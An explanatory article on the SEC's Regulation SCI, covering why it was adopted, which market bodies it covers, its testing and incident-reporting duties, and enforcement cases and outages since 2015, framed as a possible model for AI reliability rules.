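# SEC Regulation SCI as a model for AI reliability and incident rules

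## Why did the SEC write Regulation SCI, and whom does it cover?

Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI) is a rule adopted in November 2014 by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. It requires stock exchanges and a few dozen similar bodies to test their computer systems, report failures to the SEC and fix them. Lawmakers have recently begun to write reliability and incident-reporting duties for developers of advanced AI. Regulation SCI is a natural candidate for a template because it has imposed such duties on another industry for more than a decade. Its suitability for AI depends partly on what the SEC was trying to fix, and at which firms.

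Regulation SCI applies to exchanges, clearing agencies and the larger alternative trading systems (ATSs), but not to broker-dealers as such. An exchange, such as the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) or Nasdaq, is a registered marketplace that brings buyers' and sellers' orders together and polices the firms that trade on it. A clearing agency stands between buyer and seller and makes sure trades are completed and paid for. An ATS is a private venue that matches orders much as an exchange does, under lighter regulation. A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself.

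### The Flash Crash

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is connected to Regulation SCI, but more loosely than its place in accounts of the rule suggests. Those accounts often start with the crash, and the law firm Morgan Lewis' note *SEC seeks comment on proposed rule for new regulation systems* put it first among the disruptions behind the SEC's proposal.

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the afternoon of the flash crash in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carried an edited version of the report's summary. Markets were already falling on news of the European debt crisis when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's algorithm was set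 to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. The company had previously taken more than five hours to sell that many, using some manual trading and algorithms that took account of price.

High-frequency trading firms bought many of the first contracts and soon resold them. Their trading raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. In 14 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, largely passing the same positions back and forth, and finished with only about 200 more than they started with. Standing offers to buy fell to less than 1% of their level that morning. A five-second automatic pause on the futures exchange then stopped the slide in the E-Mini.

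Individual stocks fared worse. Many firms' trading systems stopped, as programmed, when prices moved too far. Some firms then withdrew from the market, so sell orders were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the close. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points before recovering to end the day down 348. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, from the securities industry trade association SIFMA, puts the market value that briefly vanished at around $1 trillion.

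Mary Schapiro, then chairman of the SEC, told Congress that the swings suggested a very severe but temporary failure of liquidity, meaning that buyers had disappeared. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit". The staff investigators did not think delays in market data were the main cause. For the most part, the machines did what their designers had built them to do, and the damage came from the way they interacted. Regulation SCI deals with a different problem, systems that fail, such as an exchange that cannot open or a data feed that stops working. If it had been in force in 2010, it would probably have done little to prevent the crash. In the joint report, though, the staff took a step towards the regulation by calling for more attention to the reliability of the exchanges' data processes.

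Regulators aimed other measures more directly at the crash:

- **Circuit breakers** halt trading after a sharp move. Market-wide breakers existed already, but none tripped on 6 May. From June 2010 the SEC approved a pilot that paused a single stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the preceding five.
- **Price bands**, which later replaced those single-stock pauses, block trades outside a set range while trading continues inside it. The industry calls them "limit up/limit down".
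- **The Market Access Rule**, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires broker-dealers with electronic access to an exchange or ATS to check orders before they reach the market.

### Failures inside the exchanges

The events that best fit Regulation SCI came later. In May 2012 Nasdaq's systems malfunctioned during Facebook's initial public offering (IPO). According to the SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014), which adopted and explained the rule, UBS reported a loss of $356 million, Citigroup put its own at close to $20 million, and Nasdaq set up a $62 million programme to compensate its members. BATS, another exchange operator, had already suffered a systems failure during its own IPO. In October 2012 Superstorm Sandy exposed weaknesses in the exchanges' plans for operating through a disaster.

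More failures followed while the SEC was working on the rule. In April 2013 a software bug kept the Chicago Board Options Exchange closed for over three hours. Traders could move much of their business to other exchanges, but not their trading in S&P 500 index options, which no other exchange listed.

The clearest case is the Nasdaq outage of 22 August 2013. All trading in Nasdaq-listed shares depended on one processor, which gathered quotes from every exchange and published them as a single feed. A rival exchange, NYSE Arca, connected and disconnected more than 20 times and sent a stream of quotes for inaccurate ticker symbols. Message traffic rose to 26 times its usual level and overwhelmed the processor. A software flaw prevented the switch to the backup, and trading in every Nasdaq-listed stock stopped for more than three hours.

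Regulators call such a system a single point of failure. Its operator could have tested both its capacity and its backup in advance. In October 2014, network hardware failed at the company that processed the equivalent data for NYSE-listed shares. The company moved to its second data centre, and normal processing resumed.

In August 2012, faulty code at Knight Capital sent a flood of unintended orders to the market and cost the firm over $400 million. It was the best-known software failure of the period, but it falls outside Regulation SCI because Knight was a broker-dealer.

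### From a voluntary programme to a binding rule

The SEC's interest in exchange technology goes back to the crash of October 1987, when heavy trading overwhelmed the markets' computers. Orders piled up unprocessed, and reports of completed trades arrived late. In 1989 the SEC responded with a policy statement, the first of two that made up its Automation Review Policy (ARP). It wrote that prices should move because investors' expectations change, not because of "investor confusion or panic resulting from operational failures". The SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2013), the proposal for the later rule, describes what followed.

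In its 1989 statement, the SEC asked self-regulatory organisations, the exchanges and similar bodies that regulate their own members under SEC oversight, to estimate how much capacity their systems needed, run stress tests, and hire an independent reviewer every year. In a second statement in 1991, it said more about those reviews and asked for real-time notice of significant outages. Together, the two statements outlined much of what became Regulation SCI.

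SEC staff turned the two statements into an inspection programme. They read documents, tested selected controls and interviewed technical staff, then sent the organisation a report with recommendations. Every registered exchange and every active registered clearing agency took part. In 2009 SEC staff reminded the exchanges that their systems had to follow the exchanges' own published rules. The word "compliance" in the rule's title reflects this concern. In 2014 the SEC sanctioned NYSE and its affiliates for several breaches of their own rules, including an automated feed that gave floor brokers information about closing orders earlier than NYSE's rules allowed.

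The programme's weakness was that participants did not have to follow its recommendations. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cited cases in which participants had not adequately acted on them, and it advised the SEC to make compliance mandatory. One part of the policy had been binding since 1998, but only on ATSs that handled at least 20% of the trading in a security, and by 2013 no ATS met that threshold.

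The SEC took nine years to propose what the auditors had advised, though it could act under existing law. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as amended in 1975, directs the SEC to help establish a national market system. It also requires exchanges, securities associations and clearing agencies to have the capacity to carry out the Act's purposes. The voluntary programme had been based on the same provisions, and Regulation SCI set out in detail what they required of computer systems.

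The commissioners voted unanimously for the proposal on 7 March 2013, and the SEC (2013) announced that enforceable rules would replace the voluntary programme. The SEC received sixty comment letters from exchanges, brokers, investors, technology vendors and academics. Most supported the aim, and the complaints were about breadth and cost. The SEC made concessions on both. It narrowed the definition of an SCI system, which is one that directly supports a core market function such as trading, clearing or market data. It also reserved the strictest duties for critical SCI systems, whose failure could halt a wider market because little or nothing can take their place. The commissioners adopted the revised rule in November 2014, again unanimously, and it took effect on 3 February 2015.

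### Whom the rule covers

Organisations covered by Regulation SCI are called SCI entities. The SEC estimated in its proposal that there would be 44. The categories in the adopting release also add up to 44 if Nasdaq is counted twice, once as an exchange and once as the operator of a data feed.

| Category | What it does | Number at adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Registered exchanges | Run public marketplaces for stocks or options | 18 |
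| Registered clearing agencies | Make sure that trades are completed and paid for | 7 |
| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | Oversees broker-dealers | 1 |
| Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board | Writes rules for the municipal bond market and publishes its price data | 1 |
| Large ATSs | Match orders in stocks | About 14 |
| Plan processors | Combine quotes and trades from many exchanges into single data feeds | 2 |
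| Exempt clearing agency (Omgeo) | Matches the details of trades before settlement | 1 |

Regulation SCI covers every stock and options exchange, however little it trades. One commenter wanted a minimum volume, but the SEC refused because brokers may have to send an order to whichever stock exchange displays the best price, even a tiny one. Coverage depends on legal status, so the count of 18 exchanges includes the National Stock Exchange, which had stopped trading that May but was still registered.

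The SEC did set a size test for ATSs. An ATS that trades exchange-listed stocks becomes an SCI entity if, in at least four of the past six months, it handled at least 1% of all dollar trading in those stocks, or at least 5% of the trading in any one of them and 0.25% of the total. About 12 ATSs met the test, and they handled roughly 66% of the dollar volume traded on ATSs in those stocks. The SEC acknowledged that its data "did not reveal an obvious threshold level" and that the numbers were a matter of judgement. When NYSE objected that an ATS could limit its trading to stay below the threshold, the SEC replied that such an ATS would pose less risk anyway.

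The SEC left platforms that trade only corporate or municipal bonds out of the final rule, although its proposal had included the larger ones. Bond trading was slower and still relied heavily on people, so an outage would do less harm. The SEC also worried that the cost of compliance would discourage automation in the bond market.

The hardest choice was whether to cover broker-dealers, and commenters disagreed. NYSE wanted the rule to cover those that execute customers' orders internally. KCG, Knight Capital's successor after a merger, wanted it to focus on services that only one or a few organisations provide. ITG, a brokerage with its own ATS, called it arbitrary to cover ATSs but leave out market makers and clearing firms whose failure could do more damage.

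The SEC gave three reasons for leaving broker-dealers out. It wanted to expand gradually from the group the voluntary programme had already inspected. It was wary of the cost. Broker-dealers also already had to comply with the Market Access Rule and with FINRA's rules on supervision and business continuity.

That last reason fits poorly with the rest of the document. ATSs are broker-dealers too, and when they cited the same rules in their own defence, the SEC answered that those rules were no substitute for Regulation SCI. The SEC justified the different treatment by saying that an ATS is covered for its role as a market, whereas an ordinary broker-dealer is not a market. That distinction is fair in law but weaker as an account of risk, since Knight had shown how much damage a broker-dealer's software could do in a morning, and the SEC itself conceded that some of the firms it was leaving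 out could pose a significant risk. It said in 2014 that it might extend the rule to them later, and in 2023 it proposed to cover the largest.

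## What must a covered firm do before, during and after a system failure?

An SCI entity's duties depend on which of its systems has a problem and what kind of problem it is. The current text of *Regulation SCI* (2014) in the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations, has eight rules, numbered 1000 to 1007. Rule 1000 defines the terms, Rule 1001 covers preparation, and Rule 1002 covers the response to a failure. Rules 1003 and 1004 add reviews, reports and tests, and Rules 1005 to 1007 deal with records and filing.

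### Which systems and which failures count

An SCI system directly supports trading, clearance and settlement, order routing, market data, market regulation or market surveillance. A clear example is an exchange's matching engine, the software that pairs buy orders with sell orders. The definition also covers systems that a vendor runs for the exchange. Some commenters warned that vendors might refuse to reveal how their products worked. The SEC replied that an exchange with such a vendor should reconsider the relationship, and that exempting vendor-run systems might have encouraged firms to outsource just to avoid the rule.

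Some SCI systems are classed as critical because they support clearing agencies' clearance and settlement, openings and closings on a stock's main listing exchange, market-wide trading halts, IPOs, the consolidated data feeds, or trading in securities that only one exchange lists. The processor behind the Nasdaq outage of August 2013 is an example. The critical category also includes any other SCI system that has few or no substitutes and whose loss would materially affect the markets, though the SEC knew of no such additional systems in 2014. Critical systems have a faster recovery target, and their failures require wider notice to members.

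Indirect SCI systems perform none of these functions, but a breach of one would be reasonably likely to threaten the security of an SCI system. An office email server is one if an intruder could reach the matching engine through it. Only the duties on security and intrusions apply to such systems. A firm that properly separates its other systems from its SCI systems has no indirect SCI systems, which the SEC saw as an incentive for strong security.

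The final rule covers only production systems, meaning those in live use. The SEC's proposal had also covered systems in development and testing. Exchanges, clearing agencies and trade groups objected that such systems exist to find problems before they reach the market. The SEC agreed, because it thought that faults in a test system were less likely to affect the markets significantly, and that firms might test less thoroughly if they had to report what went wrong.

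Regulation SCI still covers development in part. A firm must keep its development and testing methods under review and include them in its annual review, and SEC staff can inspect them. A test system that the firm has not isolated from its live systems can also count as an indirect SCI system.

An SCI event is a systems disruption, a systems compliance issue or a systems intrusion. A systems disruption is an event that disrupts, or significantly degrades, the normal operation of an SCI system. The 2013 software bug at the Chicago Board Options Exchange would qualify. The SEC had proposed a list of seven kinds of malfunction, including long queues of data and any failure to meet a service agreement. Commenters pointed out that queues are normal and that a private contract might set a stricter standard than the law needed.

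The final definition of a disruption depends on each system's normal operation, and the SEC suggested that firms set parameters in advance for what counts as normal. Scheduled maintenance is not a disruption. The failure of a main system is not one either if its backup takes over smoothly, unless the firm considers running without a further backup abnormal.

A systems compliance issue occurs when an SCI system operates in a way that breaks the Securities Exchange Act, the rules under it or the firm's own rules, even if the system has no technical malfunction. The SEC gave the example of a change that technical staff make without regulatory staff knowing. NYSE objected that every report of such an issue would be an admission of a violation. The SEC conceded that it might use a report in deciding whether to bring a case, but said an issue would not necessarily lead to one.

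A systems intrusion is any unauthorised entry into an SCI system or an indirect SCI system, not including failed attempts. Examples are malware that gets in and an employee who accidentally enters a restricted system because the access controls are weak.

### Before a failure

Rule 1001 requires written policies that are "reasonably designed" to give SCI systems adequate capacity, integrity, resiliency, availability and security. At a minimum, the firm must estimate its present and future capacity needs, run stress tests, review its development and testing methods, look for vulnerabilities, plan for disasters, set standards for handling market data, and monitor its systems for possible SCI events. It must also enforce the policies, check periodically whether they work and promptly fix any deficiencies.

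The firm initially decides how strict each policy should be, based on the risk the system poses. In comments on the proposed rule, several exchanges and trade groups called it too prescriptive, while the advocacy group Better Markets said its requirements were "so vague that they will fail to provide any meaningful improvement". The SEC kept the list of subjects the policies must cover and left the details to the firms. It also said that an SCI event does not by itself prove a violation, though it may be evidence of one.

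Disaster plans must aim to restore critical SCI systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption, such as a hurricane, and to resume trading by the next business day. Backup arrangements must be geographically diverse, so that one disaster does not disable everything. The proposal had applied the two-hour target only to clearance and settlement.

The final rule requires plans "reasonably designed to achieve" recovery within these targets, a weaker standard than the SEC's proposal, which called for backup capabilities that would "ensure" timely recovery. The targets also apply only to wide-scale disruptions, so a software fault at a single exchange does not trigger the two-hour target.

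A firm can satisfy the requirement for reasonably designed policies by following recognised industry standards, but it may also comply in other ways. These standards are information technology practices that are widely available to professionals in the financial sector and come from a US government body or a widely recognised organisation. The SEC's proposal included a table of suitable publications, but the SEC moved the list into staff guidance, which is easier to change.

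Rule 1001 separately requires policies that keep SCI systems in compliance with the law and with the firm's own rules. The policies must provide for testing every SCI system, and every change to one, before it goes live. The SEC proposed a safe harbour that would protect firms from liability under this requirement if their policies contained certain elements. It dropped the idea, partly because no published standards for systems compliance applied to all these firms, and partly because a fixed checklist might discourage them from improving. Individual staff have a safe harbour if they reasonably carried out their duties under the policies. Staff responsible for a system must also have had no reasonable cause to believe that the policies for that system were materially deficient.

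Every calendar year, objective and experienced reviewers from inside or outside the firm must assess its risks, internal controls and compliance with Regulation SCI. The firm needs to run penetration tests, in which testers try to break into its systems, only once every three years, which is a long interval for a security test. It must send the review to senior management within 30 days of the review's completion, and to the board and the SEC, with any response from management, within a further 60 days.

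Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the firm must also send the SEC a report on completed, ongoing and planned material changes to its systems. The firm writes its own criteria for what is material. The SEC originally proposed requiring 30 days' advance notice of changes, but it adopted quarterly reports instead and promised that its staff would not use them to approve or delay a change.

At least once every 12 months, a covered firm must test its disaster plans, including its backup systems, with some of its members (the firms that trade or clear through it). It chooses the members it would need to keep an orderly market going, and they must take part. Covered firms must also coordinate these tests across the industry.

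CME, which operates futures exchanges, argued that coordination was a good goal but was too far outside any one firm's control to be mandatory. The SEC answered that Superstorm Sandy had shown that voluntary testing was not enough. Some exchanges outside the storm's path could have opened, but they stayed closed partly because NYSE might not have been able to set opening and closing prices for the stocks it listed.

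### During and after a failure

The duties in Rule 1002 begin once the senior managers in charge of a system, or anyone they designate, have a "reasonable basis to conclude" that the system has suffered an SCI event. The SEC had proposed that the duties begin earlier, as soon as any employee responsible for the system, however junior, became aware of an event. Exchanges and clearing agencies objected that junior technicians could not judge what was an SCI event, that fear of liability would make them harder to hire, and that it was unclear when a person "becomes aware" of something.

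The SEC accepted most of this and took the phrase "reasonable basis to conclude" from NYSE's comment letter. It rejected a proposal by the exchange operator Direct Edge that firms notify the SEC only after confirming an event. The revised trigger gives a firm time for a preliminary look. It also means that no deadline starts while only junior staff know about a problem. The SEC tried to prevent such delays by requiring written procedures for informing senior managers "quickly", but it set no time limit.

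After the trigger, the firm must begin corrective action. It must limit the harm to investors and the market, and devote enough resources to fix the problem as soon as reasonably practicable. Several commenters feared this would push firms to act before they understood the fault. The SEC replied that finding the cause would normally be part of corrective action, and that it had not required an immediate fix.

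Notice to the SEC, by contrast, must be immediate, even outside business hours, though a phone call or an email is enough. BATS wanted the rule to say "promptly" instead, and Direct Edge predicted that immediate notice would produce countless false alarms. NYSE argued that the SEC's reasons justified immediate notice only when the agency needed to be involved. The SEC answered that it receives notices from every SCI entity, so it may recognise several small problems as parts of a larger one. For a similar reason, each firm must report separately even if the same fault affects several firms at once.

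The firm must then send a written notice within 24 hours of the trigger. Many commenters called this too short. CME asked for 48 hours, the clearing companies DTCC and OCC for 72, and BIDS, which runs an ATS, for five business days. FINRA wanted the deadline to be 24 to 48 hours after the firm had resolved the event.

The SEC kept the 24-hour deadline but reduced what the notice must contain. The firm is required to describe only the event and the systems involved. It adds what it knows about the number and types of market participants at risk, the potential effect on the market, its own response and the expected time of repair. It does so on a "good faith, best efforts basis", a standard the SEC intended to protect firms from blame for honest mistakes. This was a sensible concession, because an early notice is useful more for its speed than its completeness. Commenters also complained that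 reporting would take people away from repairs. The SEC replied that, in its experience, different staff generally do the two jobs.

The firm must then keep the SEC up to date, by phone or in writing, until it has resolved the event and closed its investigation, even if it repairs the system sooner. An event is resolved when it no longer meets the definition of a disruption, a compliance issue or an intrusion.

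The firm must file a final report within five business days after it has resolved the event and closed the investigation. If it has not done both within 30 calendar days of the event, it must file an interim report by then with whatever it knows, and the final report later. The final report must describe in detail the event's effect on the market and the firm's response, identify any of the firm's own rules that relate to the event, include copies of the notices that members received, and analyse who may have suffered a loss, with an estimate of the total. The SEC ordinarily expects it to explain the root cause as well. Rule 1002 does not limit how long an investigation can last, so it sets no latest date for the final report.

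Firms file the 24-hour notice, the interim and final reports, the annual review and the quarterly reports with the SEC on an electronic form called Form SCI, but they don't have to use it for the immediate notice or later updates. The SEC treats the information as confidential as far as the law allows, though it acknowledged that people could request it under the Freedom of Information Act.

After a disruption or a compliance issue, the firm must also promptly tell its members which systems are involved and summarise what happened. It must add details when it has them and give regular updates until it has resolved the event. These notices normally go only to members that the event may have affected. All members must receive them after a "major SCI event", which is one that has any impact on a critical SCI system or a significant impact on the firm's operations or on market participants.

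For an intrusion, the firm must give members only a summary, including the corrective action and the expected time of resolution. It may delay the summary if disclosure would probably compromise the security of its systems or an investigation, as long as it documents its reasons. The firm does not have to notify members of problems with market regulation and surveillance systems. NYSE had warned that such notices could give traders a "roadmap for violative market behavior".

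### De minimis events

A de minimis event has no impact, or a negligible one, on the firm's operations or on market participants. The firm must still take corrective action and keep records, but it does not have to notify the SEC immediately or within 24 hours, send updates, file an interim or final report, or tell its members. It summarises de minimis disruptions and intrusions in a report to the SEC within 30 days of the end of each quarter. It keeps de minimis compliance issues in its own records, which the SEC can ask to see. The SEC thought compliance issues were less likely than disruptions and intrusions to reveal problems common to several firms.

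Many commenters wanted only material events to count as SCI events. The SEC refused because a fault that seems insignificant may later prove to have caused a serious one, and because an event that barely affects one firm can do real damage at another. It set no numerical threshold for de minimis events but suggested factors to consider, such as how long the event lasted, how many securities it affected, whether it hit a critical system, whether settlement finished on time and whether it left a system without a backup.

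The firm makes this classification itself and has an incentive to treat a borderline case as de minimis. The main check is that SEC staff can later examine the records and disagree.

### A worked example

Suppose an exchange's matching engine fails at 10:00 on Monday 1 June. The exchange lists no securities of its own and the engine performs none of the critical functions, so the engine is an ordinary SCI system. Technicians alert the senior manager responsible, who concludes at 10:15 that a systems disruption has occurred. The exchange repairs the engine by 15:00, but its investigation lasts six weeks, until Monday 13 July. The five-hour halt is a major SCI event because it has a significant impact on the exchange's operations.

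| Time or deadline | Duty in this case | Duty if the impact were de minimis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 June, from 10:15 | Begin corrective action | The same, and keep a record |
| Monday 1 June, immediately after 10:15 | Phone or email the SEC | None |
| Monday 1 June, promptly after 10:15 | Notify all members, then update them until the repair | None |
| Tuesday 2 June, 10:15 | File the written notice on Form SCI | None |
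| Until Monday 13 July | Keep the SEC up to date | None |
| Wednesday 1 July | File the interim report | None |
| Monday 20 July | File the final report | None |
| Thursday 30 July | None for this event | Include the event in the quarterly summary |

The 24 hours run from the manager's conclusion at 10:15, but the 30 days run from the failure. If the exchange had closed its investigation on Wednesday 10 June, it would not have had to file an interim report, and its final report would have been due on Wednesday 17 June.

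A five-hour halt could hardly be de minimis. The right-hand column would apply to a two-second stall that delayed a handful of orders before the backup took over. If the exchange later found that the stall had cost its members significant sums, it would have to revise its assessment, and the full reporting duties would apply.

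## What does the record since 2015 show?

Firms' reports to the SEC are confidential, so the public record of Regulation SCI consists mainly of SEC settlements and outages large enough for the public to notice. Four settlements between 2018 and 2024 included charges under the rule, and in each the firm neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

| Year | Firm | Failing under Regulation SCI | Penalty paid to the SEC | Other charges in the settlement |
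|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NYSE and two affiliated exchanges | Inadequate backup plans at two of the exchanges | $14 million | Several, from four other investigations |
| 2019 | Options Clearing Corporation (OCC) | Inadequate policies for its systems | $15 million | Weak management of financial risk, among others |
| 2023 | OCC | Late notice of a systems problem | $17 million | Breaking its own rules and weak risk controls |
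| 2024 | Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) and nine subsidiaries | Late notice of an intrusion | $10 million | None |

Only the 2024 penalty was for breaches of Regulation SCI alone, so the other sums are weak evidence of how seriously the SEC takes a breach of the rule.

### A missing backup and a hidden shortfall

The SEC (2018) described its case against NYSE as the first to charge a violation of Regulation SCI. NYSE and two affiliates, NYSE American and NYSE Arca, ran separate trading systems in one New Jersey data centre and kept their backup systems in Chicago. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2018) faulted the backup arrangements, under which NYSE and NYSE American would not have started up in Chicago if a disaster had disabled the New Jersey site. Instead, Arca's backup would have run their opening and closing auctions, and trading during the day would have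 taken place on Arca, under its rules.

This plan was in place from 3 November 2015, when the duty to have disaster plans became binding, until 23 November 2016. Regulation SCI requires each exchange to plan for resuming its own trading, so it was not enough that investors could still have traded NYSE-listed shares under the plan, though that might have served the market tolerably well. The SEC charged the two exchanges over the plan itself, although no disaster had tested it.

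In 2019 OCC, the only clearing agency for options listed on US exchanges, agreed to pay the SEC and the CFTC a combined $20 million over its policies on financial risk, operations and information security (SEC 2019). The SEC said OCC had failed to comply despite warnings from SEC staff and ample time to act. Under the old voluntary programme, the staff could only have repeated their recommendations.

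OCC's second case shows how a software fault can get past every check a firm has. OCC's members contribute to a clearing fund that covers losses if a member defaults. In June 2019 the SEC approved a change to OCC's rules that added the cost of closing out a defaulting member's positions to two calculations, one for each member's margin (the collateral it must post) and one for the size of the clearing fund. The SEC counted this change among OCC's remedial efforts when it settled the first case that September, but OCC then made only half of it.

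The SEC's *In the Matter of The Options Clearing Corporation* (2023) traces the error to two project teams, one working on margin and the other on the fund's stress-testing software. Each team left the change to the fund for the other to make. Staff raised the gap several times in 2018 and logged it as a task, but the margin team closed its project without reviewing the open tasks. OCC's model validators examined each model separately, and its internal auditors relied on the validators' work.

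The omission lasted from October 2019 to May 2021. At its worst, it left the fund $588 million short of the $11.82 billion that OCC's rules required. When OCC found the mistake, it could still have covered the default of its largest member, so the error never came close to causing a collapse.

An OCC employee noticed the problem on 21 April 2021 while reviewing the firm's answers to SEC questions on another matter. The employee told a manager the same day, and the manager's knowledge triggered the reporting duty. OCC informed the SEC on 5 May but did not file a notice under Regulation SCI until 30 July, when it included the shortfall in its quarterly list of de minimis events. The SEC rejected that classification, and a shortfall of that size in a critical SCI system does not seem to qualify as de minimis.

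### The Intercontinental Exchange case

The 2024 case against ICE, which owns NYSE, raised the harder question of how much a firm should pay for late notice of an event that turns out to be minor. The SEC's *In the Matter of Intercontinental Exchange Inc* (2024) sets out the timeline.

On Thursday 15 April 2021, another company warned ICE that a known attacker might have compromised one of ICE's virtual private network (VPN) devices, which let employees connect to the corporate network remotely. The attacker had used a previously unknown flaw. On Friday, ICE found malicious code on one device and concluded that an intrusion had occurred. The device was an indirect SCI system of nine ICE subsidiaries, including NYSE, so each had its own duty to report.

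ICE's security staff responded quickly to the attack. By Friday evening they had taken the device offline and hired an outside firm to run a parallel investigation. They informed senior executives and board members, but not the legal and compliance staff at the subsidiaries, who would have had to notify the SEC.

Conflicting instructions in ICE's incident plan are part of the explanation. Under the plan, staff had to treat any intrusion as potentially reportable at once and inform the subsidiaries' compliance staff as quickly as possible. But the plan's automatic email alerts went to compliance staff only for incidents rated "high" or above, and the security team had rated this one "medium".

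On Tuesday 20 April, the security team found that the attacker had taken VPN configuration data and some information about users. It raised the rating to "high" but found no evidence that the attacker had got beyond the device. The subsidiaries' legal and compliance staff learned of the intrusion that day and classified it as de minimis. Two days later, SEC staff who were assessing reports of similar vulnerabilities contacted ICE and learned of it.

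The SEC did not dispute that the event was de minimis, but it charged the subsidiaries because they had not reached that assessment in time. A firm may skip immediate notice only if, when it concludes that an event has occurred, it reasonably estimates that the impact is nil or negligible. The subsidiaries had made no such estimate on Friday, so they owed the SEC both the immediate and the 24-hour notice. The finding on Tuesday did not excuse the missed notices. They could have called on Friday and revised their assessment later, as the rule allows.

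ICE agreed to pay $10 million. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected. In a statement quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Commissioners Peirce, Uyeda Slam SEC’s $10 Million Penalty Targeting Intercontinental Exchange (ICE)* (2024), they accepted that the subsidiaries had broken the rule but called the penalty an "overreaction". They compared the breach to a "foot fault" in tennis and suggested the case had more to do with the agency's year-end statistics than with market integrity. Ervine (2024), in *Enforcement*, reports their wider concern about steep penalties that "bear little to no relation to real-world harm". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *A $10 Million Civil Penalty for Delayed Reporting* says there was no evidence of concealment.

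Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, defended the penalty in the SEC (2024) press release, repeating the agency's original reason for requiring immediate notice, the value of seeing reports from several firms together. He added that in cybersecurity "four days can be an eternity". The penalty also reflected earlier cases against several of the subsidiaries, including the one over NYSE's backup plans.

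The SEC has the better argument on the duty to report. The flaw may have affected several organisations, including ICE, whose security staff believed the attackers worked for a foreign state. No single firm could have judged how serious such a campaign was. The SEC's case for the size of the penalty is weaker. Its order identifies no harm to investors, and reports of similar problems had already prompted the agency to call ICE.

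A large penalty for late notice may lead a firm to call the SEC sooner, but it could also lead the firm to decide within minutes that an event is de minimis and report it at the end of the quarter. OCC's misclassified shortfall shows that this risk is real.

### Outages at covered firms

The SEC's 2018 order describes two failures at NYSE exchanges that show the problems Regulation SCI had to address. Both happened in 2015, shortly before firms had to comply with the rule. In one, on 31 March, a software loop at NYSE Arca generated 212 million unwanted messages. Arca decided to suspend its own trading in 134 securities, but its staff followed the wrong procedure in their manual and halted them on every exchange for about 20 minutes. Arca took roughly two hours to resume trading in them. It then ran its closing auctions without first publishing some of the required information, and the closing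 prices of at least eight heavily traded funds differed significantly from the value of their holdings.

On 8 July 2015, NYSE and NYSE American stopped trading for about three and a half hours because customers were losing their connections to the trading systems. Alerts had been multiplying for 47 minutes before the halt, and the problem had reached 22 of the 25 main trading units 18 minutes before trading stopped. The SEC charged the exchanges with continuing to label their quotes as automated when many customers could not access those quotes. It did not charge them for the outage itself.

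Serious errors continued after the rule took effect. On 24 January 2023, NYSE opened trading in more than 250 stocks without holding their opening auctions. Prices swung sharply, and the exchange cancelled thousands of trades. NYSE attributed the failure to a manual error involving the configuration of its disaster-recovery system, which was meant to protect the exchange from disruption.

A more recent failure went better. On 15 October 2026, a network fault at Nasdaq's data centre in Carteret, New Jersey, caused gaps in the data feeds from its three US stock exchanges, as KSL reported at the time in *Nasdaq reports network disruption, US equities data feeds impacted*. The fault affected both the primary and the backup feeds at the site, according to 鲍's *纳斯达克：新泽西设施网络故障致数据馈送中断，当日已恢复正常* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Trading continued while Nasdaq directed customers to a separate feed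 from Chicago and fixed the fault in just under three hours.

These cases suggest that Regulation SCI is better at limiting damage than at preventing failure. In 2026, the backup feed in the same building failed along with the primary feed, while the one in another city kept working, which illustrates the value of the rule's geographic diversity requirement. The failures of March 2015 and January 2023 point to a gap, because in both, staff made mistakes with procedures or systems intended for emergencies. A yearly disaster drill can show that a backup works, but it is unlikely to catch a mistake made at the start of an ordinary day.

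### Why the rule's effect is hard to measure

The few publicly known outages cannot show whether exchanges fail less often than they would have without Regulation SCI. The confidential notices that firms file would be the best evidence, but even a full count would be hard to interpret. Firms reported outages voluntarily before 2015 and under threat of penalty afterwards, so a rise in reports could mean that systems failed more often or that firms reported more of their failures.

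There is also no good comparison group. All the registered exchanges became subject to the rule at about the same time, and trading technology changed in the same years for many other reasons. Comparing ATSs just above the size threshold with those just below it, which should be similar, does not solve the problem, because too few ATSs met the threshold at adoption for reliable statistics and those below it do not file SCI reports.

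The enforcement cases show more directly what happens inside firms, but they cover only a few, unrepresentative ones. They show that the SEC can find weak plans and late notices and make firms correct them. OCC's two cases in four years also show that a firm can formally satisfy its regulator without changing its software.

### The abandoned expansion

In March 2023 the SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to the largest broker-dealers and to data repositories for certain swaps. The proposal would also have required covered firms to manage the risks of relying on outside vendors, including cloud providers, and to run penetration tests every year instead of every three years.

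The proposed changes to intrusion reporting went furthest. The definition of an intrusion would have grown to include significant failed attempts to break in and attacks that disrupt a system without entering it, such as floods of traffic. Firms would also have lost the de minimis exception for intrusions and would have had to report all of them immediately. Under that rule, ICE's subsidiaries would have had to call the SEC on Friday, whether or not they judged the impact to be de minimis.

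Brokerage firms objected that customers can switch brokers more easily than the market can replace an exchange. They also said that other rules already covered them, as the SEC had argued in 2014. The objection about switching is sound for most brokers but weaker for the largest, which handle a substantial share of all trading. Commenters also warned that reports of failed attacks would make the useful notices harder to find. This objection is stronger, because large financial firms face constant intrusion attempts and "significant" is a vague test for which ones to report.

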